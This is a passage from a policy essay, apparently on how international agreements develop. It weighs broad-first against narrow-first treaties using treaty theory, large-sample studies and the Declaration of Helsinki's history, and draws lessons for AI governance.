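# Do weak universal agreements grow stronger, or do strong narrow ones spread? The historical record and AI safety

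## The question and the terms it needs

International agreements on a dangerous technology or practice usually begin in one of two ways. Either nearly every state signs a minimal text and the signatories try to strengthen it later, or a few states accept demanding rules and try to bring in the rest. In December 2026 governments face this choice over artificial intelligence (AI). They can seek a short text that the United States, China and the other large powers would all sign, or strict rules among a few states.

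Proposals of both kinds exist. In September the Group of 20 (G20), a forum of large economies, agreed on principles for emerging technologies that are meant to speed up innovation, investment and growth, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The United States, which hosts the G20's leaders in Miami in December, does not want to build on them. A White House official said that Washington would press the other members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when it presides over the G20 in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). At the strict end, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains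 a researchers' draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. Each would gather its own evidence that the others comply, and at first only these two would sit on the council that runs the agreement.

An agreement can start with many members and minimal duties that later become stricter (broad-first), or start with a few members and stronger duties and later add members (narrow-first). Bodansky and Diringer (2010), in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, give examples of both from outside AI. In the late 1980s, voluntary codes introduced a procedure by which importing countries consent in advance to shipments of hazardous pesticides and chemicals, and in 1998 the Rotterdam Convention made this broad-first arrangement law. The European Union took the narrow-first route. It started in the 1950s with a few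 states and a fairly deep agreement on economic integration, and had 27 members by 2010. But Bodansky and Diringer see "nothing inevitable" in such growth, and agreements can also weaken. In 1966 the European states limited the majority voting that their founding treaty provided for.

### Depth and breadth

Suppose ten states surround a sea and each discharges 100 tonnes of waste into it a year. All ten are already building treatment plants that will cut this to 95 tonnes. They now sign a treaty that limits each state to 95 tonnes a year. Every state has joined and will comply, but the sea will receive 950 tonnes a year, the same as it would have without the treaty.

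Three of the ten could instead agree to limit themselves to 50 tonnes each, and the sea would then receive 815 tonnes. But if the ten-member treaty lowers its limit to 80 a few years later, the total falls to 800, and the three-member treaty no longer does better unless other states have joined it by then. Much of the argument about which kind of agreement to seek first is about how likely the broad treaty is to tighten, compared with how likely the strict one is to gain members.

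Depth is how far an agreement makes its parties act differently from how they would have acted without it. The definition comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). In the example, the strict treaty has a depth of 45 tonnes per state, measured from the 95 tonnes each would have reached anyway, and the universal one begins with a depth of zero.

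Breadth is how many of the states that matter to a problem have joined, which can differ a good deal from the total number of members. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar treaty on customs duties, began in 1947 with only 23 members. Gilligan (2004) points out in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that these were about 60 percent of the world's market economies and did a much larger share of world trade. An AI agreement would be narrow without the few states that can build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, even if many other states signed.

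Outsiders' reasons for joining a treaty depend on whether its benefits are excludable, meaning that members can withhold them from states outside. In Gilligan's illustration, a state can charge one tariff on goods from a treaty partner and another on goods from everyone else, but it can emit only one amount of ozone-depleting gas, so non-members gain from its restraint as much as members do. The seven states outside the strict treaty in the example get a cleaner sea whether or not they sign, so the treaty gives them no reason to join.

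### Two senses of "narrow"

"Start narrow" can mean that an agreement begins with few members or that it begins by covering few activities. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), who compared how states design international institutions, treat membership and scope as separate dimensions, a distinction that should be observed more often. Bodansky and Diringer, for instance, use "broadening" both for a regime that admits new states and for one that takes on new subjects.

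The breadth of an agreement's membership and the breadth of its subject vary independently. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree* (2026). That agreement is narrow in both senses, with two parties and one activity. The European Union has limited membership and a very wide subject. A ban on a single weapon, open to every state, has a narrow subject but wide potential membership. The 1992 climate convention is wide in both senses, since nearly all states are parties and it covers all greenhouse gases.

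Narrow membership and narrow subject matter also have different drawbacks. When membership is narrow, the dangerous activity can move to a state outside the agreement, and outsiders may resent rules they had no part in writing. The small group of states that ran Antarctica under the 1959 treaty faced that complaint for years. When the subject is narrow, the activity can change form until the rule no longer covers it. Someone who advises governments to "start narrow" on AI may mean that Washington and Beijing should agree on a large body of rules between them, or that every state should renounce one thing, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons. A historical case that supports one of these proposals may be irrelevant to the other.

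### How a text comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines nearly all of the legal terms needed here. Where a treaty also needs ratification, signature shows that a state is willing to continue the process and obliges it in good faith not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but does not bind it to the treaty's terms. Ratification is the later act by which the state consents to be bound, usually after its parliament has approved. A state that joins after others have negotiated and signed the treaty does so by accession, which has the same effect as ratification. Entry into force is the date from which the treaty has legal effect for the states that have consented. Treaties commonly require a minimum number of ratifications for this, and some also require ratification by particular states, any one of which can then prevent the treaty from entering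 into force.

A binding text is one that its parties intend to create legal rights and duties. Non-binding texts, often titled "declaration", state aims. The distinction matters less than it seems to. Bodansky and Diringer list other things people mean by "binding": mandatory wording ("shall" rather than "should"), precise duties, and review of performance. The Ramsar Convention on wetlands is a binding treaty that requires "wise use" of wetlands, but this phrase constrained the parties little until they defined it in later decisions. By contrast, a non-binding United Nations General Assembly resolution greatly reduced driftnet fishing on the high seas.

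A framework convention is a general treaty that sets aims and institutions, and a protocol is a later treaty under it with specific duties. The standard example is the Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer, followed by the Montreal Protocol of 1987. States often prefer adding a protocol to amending the original treaty, because an amendment needs the consent of every party unless the treaty provides otherwise. Under that rule, any one member of a 190-member treaty can block a change. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, though this divides the treaty's members into those with the new duties and those without.

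Strengthening is any later change that makes a treaty's duties stricter, more precise, binding, verified or enforced. The word "ratchet" is best kept for a procedure within a treaty that is meant to produce such changes repeatedly. Verification covers the inspections, data and other means parties use to check on one another. Withdrawal is a party's lawful exit, normally after a notice period set by the treaty. A state that dislikes a clause can sometimes enter a reservation, a declaration that the clause will not apply to it, so two parties to the same treaty may have accepted different duties.

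### Why signatures and high compliance prove little

Many signatures are weak evidence that an agreement works, because a state can sign without being bound, or ratify because it already does what the text requires. An agreement is hollow if many states have joined it but it has changed little in what they do. Compliance looks like a better measure. In the early 1990s a group of scholars, among them Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, found that states keep most of their treaty promises even though hardly anyone punishes breaches. They attributed the remaining breaches to vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity, and social or economic changes that governments could not control. They recommended assistance and transparency, and had little faith in sanctions.

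Downs and colleagues accepted the finding that states mostly comply with treaties, but rejected the lesson drawn from it. States choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. The article compares them to school orchestras. A school board member whose district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent attends concerts there and in a district that has cut nothing. She hears about the same small number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, a high compliance rate means little unless one knows how much the treaty required states to change.

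The article's model of a tariff treaty shows why states are drawn to the easy parts of an agreement. Two states with tariffs of 100 percent can both gain by cutting them, but each would gain more, for a while, by keeping its own tariff up while the other's comes down. As the cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit, and the only deterrent is that the cheated partner will raise its tariffs again for some period. With the article's assumed numbers, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but a cut of more than about 37 percent cannot be sustained even if retaliation lasts forever. States that are unwilling to punish each other will therefore write shallow treaties and comply with them.

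The article's best examples come from the arms agreements of the Cold War. The interim agreement of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles at a time when the Americans had none under construction, and it let the Soviets finish those they were building. Its successor, SALT II, left room for total nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Compliance with such terms is almost no evidence of restraint. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its parties broke it often. For example, two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000.

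Compliance is evidence of an agreement's effect when the duty is expensive. From 1954 to 1978, international limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little success, and discharges ran at several times the legal limit. New rules in 1978 required separate tanks for ballast water. Nearly all owners installed them, even though the tanks added expense and took up cargo space. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000.

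The weak point of the 1996 argument is that depth depends on a guess about what states would otherwise have done, and Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates are crude. The START treaty cut the strategic warheads it counted by about 40 percent, but the Soviet state whose arsenal it was meant to limit was disappearing. They also class the Montreal Protocol as shallow because most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. That may be true of its first years, but it is less true of the later ones, when the parties tightened the limits and added more chemicals. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement together. An agreement that starts shallow can therefore become deeper. But good behaviour in the shallow years, which advocates of the broad-first route often rely on, is a poor guide to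 what states will do once their duties become demanding.

### Six questions for each case

The same questions apply to every agreement in the chapters that follow:

- What did the first text require, in terms that an outsider could check?
- What did the parties add later, whether stricter limits, legal force, verification, new members or new subjects?
- How many years did each addition take?
- What set it off? A disaster, a scientific finding, a cheap substitute and a change of government are all possible, as is the agreement's own timetable. If the cause lay outside the agreement, the first text deserves less of the credit.
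- Did behaviour change, compared with the trend before the text?
- Who left, and which important states never came in?

The number of years matters more for AI than it did for most earlier subjects. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts the slow, roughly linear depletion of the ozone layer with the exponential pace of AI development. If the paper is right about that difference, a route that took fifteen years and succeeded in another field could still be too slow for AI. The paper considers a two-stage agreement, whose first stage would end once experts had specified what adequate preparation for advanced AI looks like. Restrictions could apply from that first stage, whereas the Vienna Convention contained no binding cuts.

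### The choice of cases

The evidence comes from seven historical cases: the Declaration of Helsinki on medical research; the Oviedo Convention and the limits on embryo research; the ozone treaties; the climate agreements; the rules on nuclear tests, safeguards and exports; the bans on biological and chemical weapons; and the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. In each case, governments or professions tried to restrain something that some of their own members expected to gain from, as they would with AI. Each also has an identifiable first text and a long enough history to judge. The most recent of these texts, on cluster munitions, dates from 2008. The AI commitments made since 2023 are an eighth case, too recent to judge.

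These seven agreements are well known, which is a problem because well-known agreements include too many successes. Students of trade learn about GATT, but few hear much about the International Trade Organization, a more ambitious body that failed when the United States refused to join. Histories of environmental law cover the ozone agreements far more than the Mediterranean Plan, which won general consent by dropping every meaningful limit on dumping and was followed by a rise in pollution.

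The distortion probably affects the two routes unequally. A universal treaty that never grew stronger remains in force, where anyone can cite it as a failure. A strict treaty that too few states joined may never enter into force, and then hardly anyone remembers it. The narrow beginnings that people can name are mostly the ones that spread, so a tally of famous cases is likely to make the narrow-first route look more successful than it is. Large statistical samples correct part of this bias by including obscure treaties, but they also miss treaties that were never concluded.

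## What theory and large samples of treaties say

Famous treaties are a poor sample, so this section uses evidence that depends less on them. Political scientists have modelled how states bargain over treaties, and the models give reasons for starting with a weak universal agreement and for starting with a strong narrow one. Political scientists have also counted and compared hundreds of treaties, which shows how often states change a treaty after signing it and whether strict terms keep states away.

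### Admitting the willing first

The main argument for starting narrow comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). They note that many multilateral organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope to have. They argue that founders can have a good reason for this, because a large organisation that starts small tends to end up with deeper cooperation than one that starts large.

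Suppose 31 states are numbered by how much cooperation they want, from state 1, which wants the most, to state 31, which wants the least. They all join a treaty that sets one level of cooperation for its members, and changing that level takes a two-thirds majority, or 21 votes. If the treaty starts at the level state 25 would choose, 24 states want it stricter, and they can tighten it as far as state 21's level, where only 20 still want more. If it starts at state 5's level, 26 states want it looser, and they can loosen it as far as state 11's level, where only 20 still want less. A treaty that starts anywhere between those two levels stays there, because neither side has 21 votes.

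Suppose the treaty begins in the middle, at state 16's level, and over the next decade every state comes to want more cooperation, by eight places on the original scale. The stable range moves with their preferences and now runs from 3 to 13. The treaty, still at 16, lies outside it, so the members tighten it, but only to 13, the level the 21st state now prefers. That is the end of the range with the least cooperation, and the treaty will stay there as long as preferences keep moving in the same direction, because each further step has to wait until the 21st most willing state wants it. An all-inclusive treaty therefore keeps the advantage of an ambitious start only until the stable range moves past its starting level.

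Admitting the willing states first avoids much of this. Suppose that only states 1 to 10 found the treaty, with their original preferences. A two-thirds majority takes seven votes, so if the founders tighten from a low level, they will stop at state 7's preferred level. They then admit the others one by one, the most willing first. There is no two-thirds majority for loosening the treaty until the 21st member joins, when states 8 to 21 supply the 14 votes needed. Even if all 31 states eventually join and no preferences change, loosening by small steps will stop at state 11's level. If all 31 had joined on the first day and tightened from a low level, they would have stopped at state 21's. The founders can do better still by admitting each state only after its preferences have moved close to the treaty's level, so that a two-thirds majority for loosening never forms.

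The stable range depends a good deal on the voting rule. Under consensus, which many universal bodies practise, it would run from state 1 to state 31 in this example, so states could neither loosen a strict treaty nor tighten a weak one.

Downs and colleagues say their method suits security agreements least. An arms treaty that starts with the states most willing to disarm excludes the states whose weapons worry them, and may make its members less safe. They also say the order of admission hardly matters if preferences change very fast, since the reluctant states then become willing to join before the founders have gained much by keeping them out. One could add that outsiders may never become willing to join if they profit from staying outside or resent being kept out, and the agreement then stays small.

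The three scholars also tested the idea on 20 treaties. The 13 that began with an inclusive membership had an average depth of 1.62 on the scholars' scale, and the seven that admitted members in sequence averaged 3.43. The gap is large, but seven treaties are a small sample, and the founders chose the route in every case. A few states that already agree on a great deal are likely both to start small and to write a strict text, so comparing averages cannot separate the effect of prior agreement from any effect of admitting members in sequence.

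### One rule for all, or different duties

Gilligan traced the result to the assumption that all members must obey the same rule, so each reluctant state that joins pulls the common standard towards what it wants. But many treaties set different duties for different members. The Montreal Protocol, for example, set different limits on ozone-depleting substances for the United States than for Japan or Canada. If two keen states and a reluctant one share a sea, the keen states have no reason to pollute more when the third joins, because it wants a lenient limit for itself and gains nothing from lenient limits for the others.

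In Gilligan's own model, one state drafts a treaty that names a limit for each state it invites, and the invited states accept or refuse. The drafter has to offer each of them enough to make signing worthwhile and cheating unattractive. In an example with five states, four would each emit one unit of pollution without a treaty, and the fifth, which cares most about its freedom to pollute, would emit two.

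| Pollution | No treaty | Four willing states sign | All five sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that drafts the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three willing states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

The reluctant state cuts by only a third, but including it makes the others cut more, because its reduction is worth a lot to them and the drafter can ask more of them in return. The broad treaty is therefore also the deeper one, and keeping out half-hearted states would have left the sea more polluted.

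This helps the broad-first route where duties can vary by degree, as with emissions or tariffs, but some subjects do not allow that. Gilligan's example is the European currency union, which has a single money supply and therefore a single monetary policy. Its founders did worry about broad membership, and they set conditions on deficits and inflation that kept some states waiting. A ban is an even clearer case, because it requires every state to reach zero. Negotiators can give states different deadlines, but a longer deadline will not satisfy a state that wants to keep what is banned permanently.

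The model also assumes that if any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round and bargaining continues. Gilligan needs this assumption because the reluctant state would rather stay outside a four-member treaty, where it gets a cleaner sea without having to do anything, than join a five-member one. Real treaties seldom require every relevant state to ratify before they take effect, so a state in this position can wait for the others to sign.

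### Why outsiders join or stay out

States can gain by waiting to join a treaty when non-members also get its benefits, as with cuts to pollution or weapons stockpiles. These treaties are also harder to enforce. Members of a trade agreement can raise tariffs against the one state that cheated, but members of a pollution treaty can retaliate only by polluting more, which hurts all of them.

Negotiators have two partial remedies. They can require a minimum number of ratifications before the treaty takes effect, so that a state that holds out risks having no treaty. They can also attach a benefit that outsiders do not get, such as money, technology or shared research. A study by Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, strongly supports the second remedy. They recorded whether each of 211 global environmental treaties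 and protocols, all open to every state, had certain features. They then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the number of ratifications by 2006, controlling for the treaty's age and subject.

Treaties that promised aid to developing countries had about seven and a half times as many ratifications as otherwise similar treaties without aid. Aid open to all members raised ratifications by 79 percent. Quantified targets lowered them by 30 percent, which fits the supposed trade-off between depth and breadth. Monitoring and enforcement clauses made no detectable difference, and dispute settlement clauses raised ratifications by 29 percent. The study concludes that negotiators need not always weaken a treaty to win members.

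That conclusion is partly too optimistic, and Bernauer and colleagues give most of the reasons themselves. They coded features as present or absent, so an inspection clause that allows surprise visits counts the same as one that asks for a yearly letter. They suspect that most of the monitoring and enforcement clauses in their sample were "little more than nominal", which would have given states no reason to fear them. The sample also includes only finished treaties, after the hardest bargaining is over. It leaves out problems that never reached a treaty, and negotiators may have weakened some treaties to attract members, so the study probably understates how much strict targets deter states. Finally, a count of ratifications measures total membership, which can be high when breadth is low.

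### Trust, learning and tipping points

The argument for starting with a weak agreement depends on it growing stronger after states sign it. Bodansky and Diringer give four reasons why international arrangements tend to grow in stages. States need time to agree that a problem exists. They can try out a policy before they commit to it. Rules have to keep up with changes in science and technology. And governments will accept strong institutions only after watching weaker ones operate fairly for some years.

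Air pollution in Europe is their best illustration of the first point. When states from both sides of the Cold War adopted a convention on it in 1979, they disagreed on how serious acid rain was and whether it called for strong measures. They promised little beyond monitoring and research. The data reduced the uncertainty, and in 1985 a protocol set the first binding cuts, requiring sulphur emissions to fall by at least 30 percent. Protocols on nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds followed, and in 1999 the parties brought several pollutants under a single protocol.

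The European Court of Human Rights is an example of how slowly trust can build. States adopted the human rights convention in 1950. The Court was created in 1958, decided its first case in 1960, and first found a violation in 1968. By 1970 it had issued only nine judgments. States could join the convention without accepting the Court's jurisdiction or the right of individuals to complain, and many did. They accepted both one by one as the Court became familiar. All members now accept them, and by 2010 the Court was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year. An optional clause of this kind is useful because it puts the strong duty into the text from the start without requiring every member to take it on.

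The GATT started with no procedure for disputes. In the 1950s, panels of government officials began to hear them and look for outcomes that everyone could accept, but either side could block the process at any stage. Panels gained authority in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1994, nearly fifty years after the GATT began, its members agreed to make the system binding and add a permanent appeals body under the new World Trade Organization (WTO).

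These examples show that weak arrangements can become strong, but they are weaker evidence for the other half of the broad-first argument, that an agreement should start with nearly everyone. The GATT had few founders, though they were commercially important, and the human rights system began among like-minded European governments, which presumably made trust easier to build. Bodansky and Diringer themselves list the advantages of starting small. The founders can write the agreement they want and make decisions more easily, and the arrangement then grows by showing that it works instead of by making concessions at the outset. Their case for gradual growth in climate policy is also modest. They called it the most politically promising course at the time, but admitted that it might not cut emissions fast enough.

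*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink 1998) gives a different account of how commitments spread. It divides the life of an international norm, meaning a shared standard of proper conduct, into three stages. Campaigners first persuade a number of governments to adopt the norm. After a tipping point, other governments adopt it quickly in a cascade, often without much pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate and to belong. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Women's suffrage followed this course. Until about 1930, countries gave women the vote where there were strong domestic movements for it, and after that the example of other states mattered more.

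Finnemore and Sikkink thought that the tipping point rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that some states matter more than others, above all those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. Their theory gives some support to both routes, since a few pioneers can set off a cascade, and every government can learn from a universal declaration what respectable states are expected to do. It also explains why a state might join when it could free-ride, since members can deny outsiders the reputational benefit of joining. But governments that adopt a norm for the sake of appearances may do little else about it, so a cascade of signatures could produce an ineffective agreement as easily as an effective one.

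### How often states change their treaties

If weak agreements usually grew stronger, we would expect many amendments and protocols in a large sample of treaties. *Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) tracked 371 environmental treaties that at least three states concluded between 1945 and 2015. By the end of 2015, the parties had added a protocol or an amendment to 141 of them (38 percent) and had not formally changed the other 230.

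Even the figure of 38 percent overstates how often states strengthened a treaty, because the study counted every kind of change, whether it tightened duties, loosened them or reorganized a committee. But the study also missed some strengthening, because it left out decisions that parties make without changing the text. Parties to the Inter-American convention on sea turtles have not amended it since 1996, but they have added to it through many resolutions.

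The study uses a statistical model to estimate which treaties states change sooner and more often. The strongest predictor is trouble with ratification. For every additional tenth of the original signatories that have not ratified, the estimated rate of change rises by roughly 40 percent. Treaties that more states joined later are also more likely to change. Both patterns fit the idea that governments revise a treaty when they learn something new about one another, but neither implies that the treaty becomes stricter. A change meant to win over a state that has refused to ratify may well be a concession.

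New members can also overturn a treaty's purpose. Ten countries, mostly whaling nations, concluded the whaling convention in 1946 to manage stocks for continued hunting. By 1982 it had 37 members, many with no whaling industry, and they voted to set commercial whaling limits at zero. Widening led to a much stricter rule in this case, the reverse of what happens when reluctant states join last.

Regular meetings of the parties also seem to help. In the study's main model, this result appears only after the researchers remove treaties with extreme numbers of changes, such as the convention on pollution from ships, but it holds when they analyse protocols and amendments separately. Treaties that started with more restrictions were changed sooner than looser ones, which is more awkward for the broad-first route. Laurens and colleagues suggest that states watch demanding commitments more closely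 and adjust them more often. The link between restrictions and earlier changes fades when they analyse protocols and amendments separately, but the data give no sign that states are more likely to go back and improve shallow treaties.

Böhmelt (2026), in *Dynamic environmental agreements and lower income countries*, used a larger collection of 647 environmental treaties from the same period and found that states had amended almost 16 percent of them at least once. The share is lower mainly because this collection counts a protocol as a separate treaty, not as a change to the old one. Böhmelt cites an estimate by the scholars who compiled the data that more than 90 percent of the amendments probably aimed at stronger protection. But most treaties in both collections were never changed, so they were never strengthened in this way.

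Böhmelt mainly studied how poorer members affect a treaty's chances of amendment, and found that the effect depends on trade. When the founding members' trade was about 12 percent of national income, treaties among poorer states were almost 25 percentage points more likely to be amended than treaties among richer ones. When it was above about 40 percent, they were less likely to be amended. Böhmelt's explanation is that poor states suffer most from environmental damage and want protection, until they come to depend on exports that stricter rules would make more expensive. The data fit this explanation only loosely. They cover trade in all goods, not just polluting ones, and a treaty counts as lower-income if its founders' average income is in the bottom half of the sample. A convention with some 70 amendments, like the one on whaling, also counts the same as a treaty with one.

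### What happens as membership grows

Trade is one of the few fields where researchers can use states' behavior to estimate an institution's depth each year as its membership grows. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them. They measured how much the institution matters by how far trade between two members exceeds what the model would otherwise predict. Their main sample has about 681,000 observations from 1948 to 2012, each recording one country's imports from another in a single year.

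In 1948, when the GATT was in effect for only ten members, it was associated with roughly 20 percent more trade between any two of them. The effect shrank as more countries joined and was no longer distinguishable from zero by around 1964, when there were about 60 members. The WTO was associated with nearly 50 percent more trade between members in 1995, when it had 98, but that effect had also faded by about 2005, when it had 148.

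The researchers blame the decline on consensus. Any state could block a new rule, so governments were free to replace the tariffs they had given up with barriers the rules did not cover. A state that lost a dispute could also block the report against it. According to research they cite, defendants fully complied with only two-fifths of the GATT rulings against them and did not comply at all with nearly a third. The main exception to the decline was the negotiation that created the WTO, where the United States and the European Community used their power to force a conclusion. The next round opened in 2001 and ended without success after 14 years.

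This is the closest thing to direct evidence that widening dilutes an agreement, but it has two weaknesses. First, Bearce and colleagues also tried a method that keeps pairs of countries with little or no trade, which brought the sample to more than a million observations. With this method, the GATT had no positive effect at any size, so there was no decline to explain, though the WTO's effect still declined as it grew. Second, membership rose almost every year, which makes the effects of size and age hard to separate. The benefits may have worn off over time for other reasons, such as members making the easiest tariff cuts first.

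In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 studies of treaty effects and pooled the results of the 82 they judged higher in quality. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those on the environment, human rights, the conduct of war, shipping and security mostly did not. Where treaties did have an effect, it seemed to come more from persuasion and social pressure than from slow legal processes. That is closer to Finnemore and Sikkink's account than to one based on the gradual growth of courts.

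Trade and finance are also the fields in which members can most easily withhold benefits from outsiders and cheats, so the result roughly fits Gilligan's distinction. But a synthesis has the same faults as the studies in it. Most of them have to guess how states would have behaved without the treaty, and a comparison of members with non-members would miss any change the treaty caused equally in both.

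Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement was the only feature negotiators can choose that might make treaties outside trade and finance work better. Bernauer and colleagues found that enforcement had no visible effect on ratification. Together, these findings would mean that negotiators can add enforcement without losing many members. But if most of the enforcement clauses in the sample were as weak as the researchers suspect, nobody has yet measured how many states would stay away from strong ones.

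## The Declaration of Helsinki, 1964 to 2024

Medical research on human beings had a strict code before it had a widely accepted one. In August 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted 16 people, most of them doctors, over experiments that had tortured and killed concentration-camp prisoners. The judges also set out ten conditions for acceptable experiments, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", and the ninth lets the subject end the experiment. *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) reports that by 1997 no nation had adopted the whole Code as law and no major medical association had adopted it as its code of ethics. According to lecture slides by the historian Susan Lederer, many American researchers thought the Code unworkable because it would have stopped experiments on children, the dying, the mentally ill and people in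 institutions. They also saw it as a rule for Nazis that careful doctors did not need.

The World Medical Association, founded in 1947, set out to write a code that doctors could work with. Its members are national medical associations, 114 of them according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. No state belongs to the association, so it cannot make law, and it has no inspectors.

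The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964) was 713 words long, and its introduction called the standards "only a guide to physicians all over the world". In research with no therapeutic value for the subject, the doctor had to explain the experiment and obtain free consent, normally in writing, and the subject could withdraw. A guardian could consent for a legally incompetent subject, which the Nuremberg Code had not allowed. In research that was also treatment, the doctor was to seek consent only "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology". The researcher had to weigh the risks against the benefits, but nobody else had to review that judgment.

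Critics called this a retreat from the Nuremberg Code. But according to Goodyear, Krleza-Jeric and Lemmens's *The Declaration of Helsinki* (2007), the Code had little effect on practice because of its link with Nazi crimes, while the Declaration became part of the culture of research. The Declaration therefore started broad and succeeded where a stricter text had not. The comparison is not quite fair, because no organisation had the job of promoting or updating the Code.

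### What the revisions added

The association has revised the Declaration eight times. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1975) made the first large change. Researchers now had to write a plan of the experiment, called a protocol, and send it to an independent committee for "consideration, comment and guidance". They also had to tell subjects the study's aims, methods, benefits and hazards. A doctor who thought it essential not to seek a patient's consent had to give the committee reasons. Journals were to refuse reports of research that broke the rules.

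The Declaration first required researchers to consult a committee in 1975, eleven years after the original text. Since 1966, the US Public Health Service had required committee review of the research it funded. Shuster had reservations about the change and thought the World Medical Association was trying to use review by colleagues to supplement, and even replace, the patient's consent in therapeutic research.

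The revisions of 1983, 1989 and 1996 changed little. The World Medical Association (2000) then rewrote much of the text. Committees gained the right to monitor trials under way, and researchers had to disclose their funding and conflicts of interest and make negative results public. The old introduction had stated that doctors remained answerable to their own countries' laws. The new one put the Declaration above those laws by stating that no national requirement "should be allowed to reduce or eliminate" its protections, although a private association has no means of enforcing this.

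The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2008) required researchers to enter every clinical trial in a public database before recruiting the first subject, and to publish their results. A committee now had to approve each study before it began, whereas in 1975 it had only commented. Schmidt, Mehring and McMillan found in *Interpreting the declaration of Helsinki (2008)* that about two-thirds of the duties in the 2000 version used "should" and one-third "must", and that these proportions were reversed in 2008. The 2008 wording was nearly weaker, since the penultimate draft had replaced almost every "must" with "should".

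In 2013 the association added a duty to compensate and treat people injured by research. The October 2024 text uses "participants" instead of "subjects" and applies to everyone involved in medical research, not mainly to physicians. It also warns that excluding vulnerable people from research can itself harm them (Lindholm, Karjalainen and Launis, 2025, *Chasing 'vulnerability' across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki*). The 2024 text has 2,769 words, almost four times as many as the original.

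Nearly all of the changes to the declaration strengthened it. The main exceptions are two paragraphs, on placebos and on care after a trial, which the World Medical Association tightened in 2000 and then loosened.

### How a guide for doctors gained force

Goodyear and colleagues judged that the Declaration has limited direct legal authority but considerable moral authority. Most of its practical effect has come from bodies that control something researchers need. From 1975 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may be sold in the United States, expected certain foreign trials submitted to it to meet the Declaration's standards. American rules for research at federally funded institutions drew on both the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration, and they require a committee to approve research before it begins. The European Union's clinical trials regulation, in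 effect since 2022, refers to the Declaration's principles.

Trial registration shows how much journals' control over publication matters. Companies and researchers could once run several trials and publish only the favourable ones. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of leading journals, announced that its members would refuse to publish trials that had not been registered in advance. Registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register, rose by 73 percent between May and October 2005, from 13,153 to 22,714, as the editors' deadline passed (Zarin, Tse and Ide, *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, 2005). The World Medical Association did not add registration to the Declaration until 2008, so the Declaration can explain little of the increase.

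Reporting of results has gone less well, even where the law requires it. Under a 2007 US statute, sponsors of many trials must post results on the register within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had met the deadline for 41 percent and had posted results, on time or late, for 64 percent. The law provides for fines, but the government had not imposed any. Sponsors therefore lost very little by withholding results, whereas failing to register a trial keeps it out of the leading journals.

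Compliance also looks patchy on duties that no journal or regulator insists on. Among the trials listed in *Globalization in clinical drug development for sickle cell disease*, only one protocol had clear measures to give participants the drug after the trial ended. *New pharmacotherapies for the erythropoietic protoporphyrias* reports that researchers are testing every new drug for this group of rare light-sensitivity disorders against a placebo, even though an approved treatment exists. These are small samples from two diseases, but they fit the general complaint, reported by Goodyear and colleagues, that researchers violate the Declaration daily and nobody monitors them.

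### The quarrel over placebos

In 1994 an American and French trial showed that a long course of the drug AZT cut the transmission of HIV from mother to child by about two-thirds. Most poor countries could not afford it, so researchers tested shorter, cheaper courses in several developing countries and gave the women in the control groups a placebo.

Defenders of these trials argued that the women would have received no AZT anyway, and that the practical question was whether a short course was better than nothing. Critics answered that no committee in a rich country would have allowed a placebo once an effective treatment existed, so the researchers were applying a lower standard to the poor. Since 1975 the Declaration had promised every patient in a study, including the controls, "the best proven diagnostic and therapeutic method", but it did not say whether this meant the best in the world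 or the best available locally.

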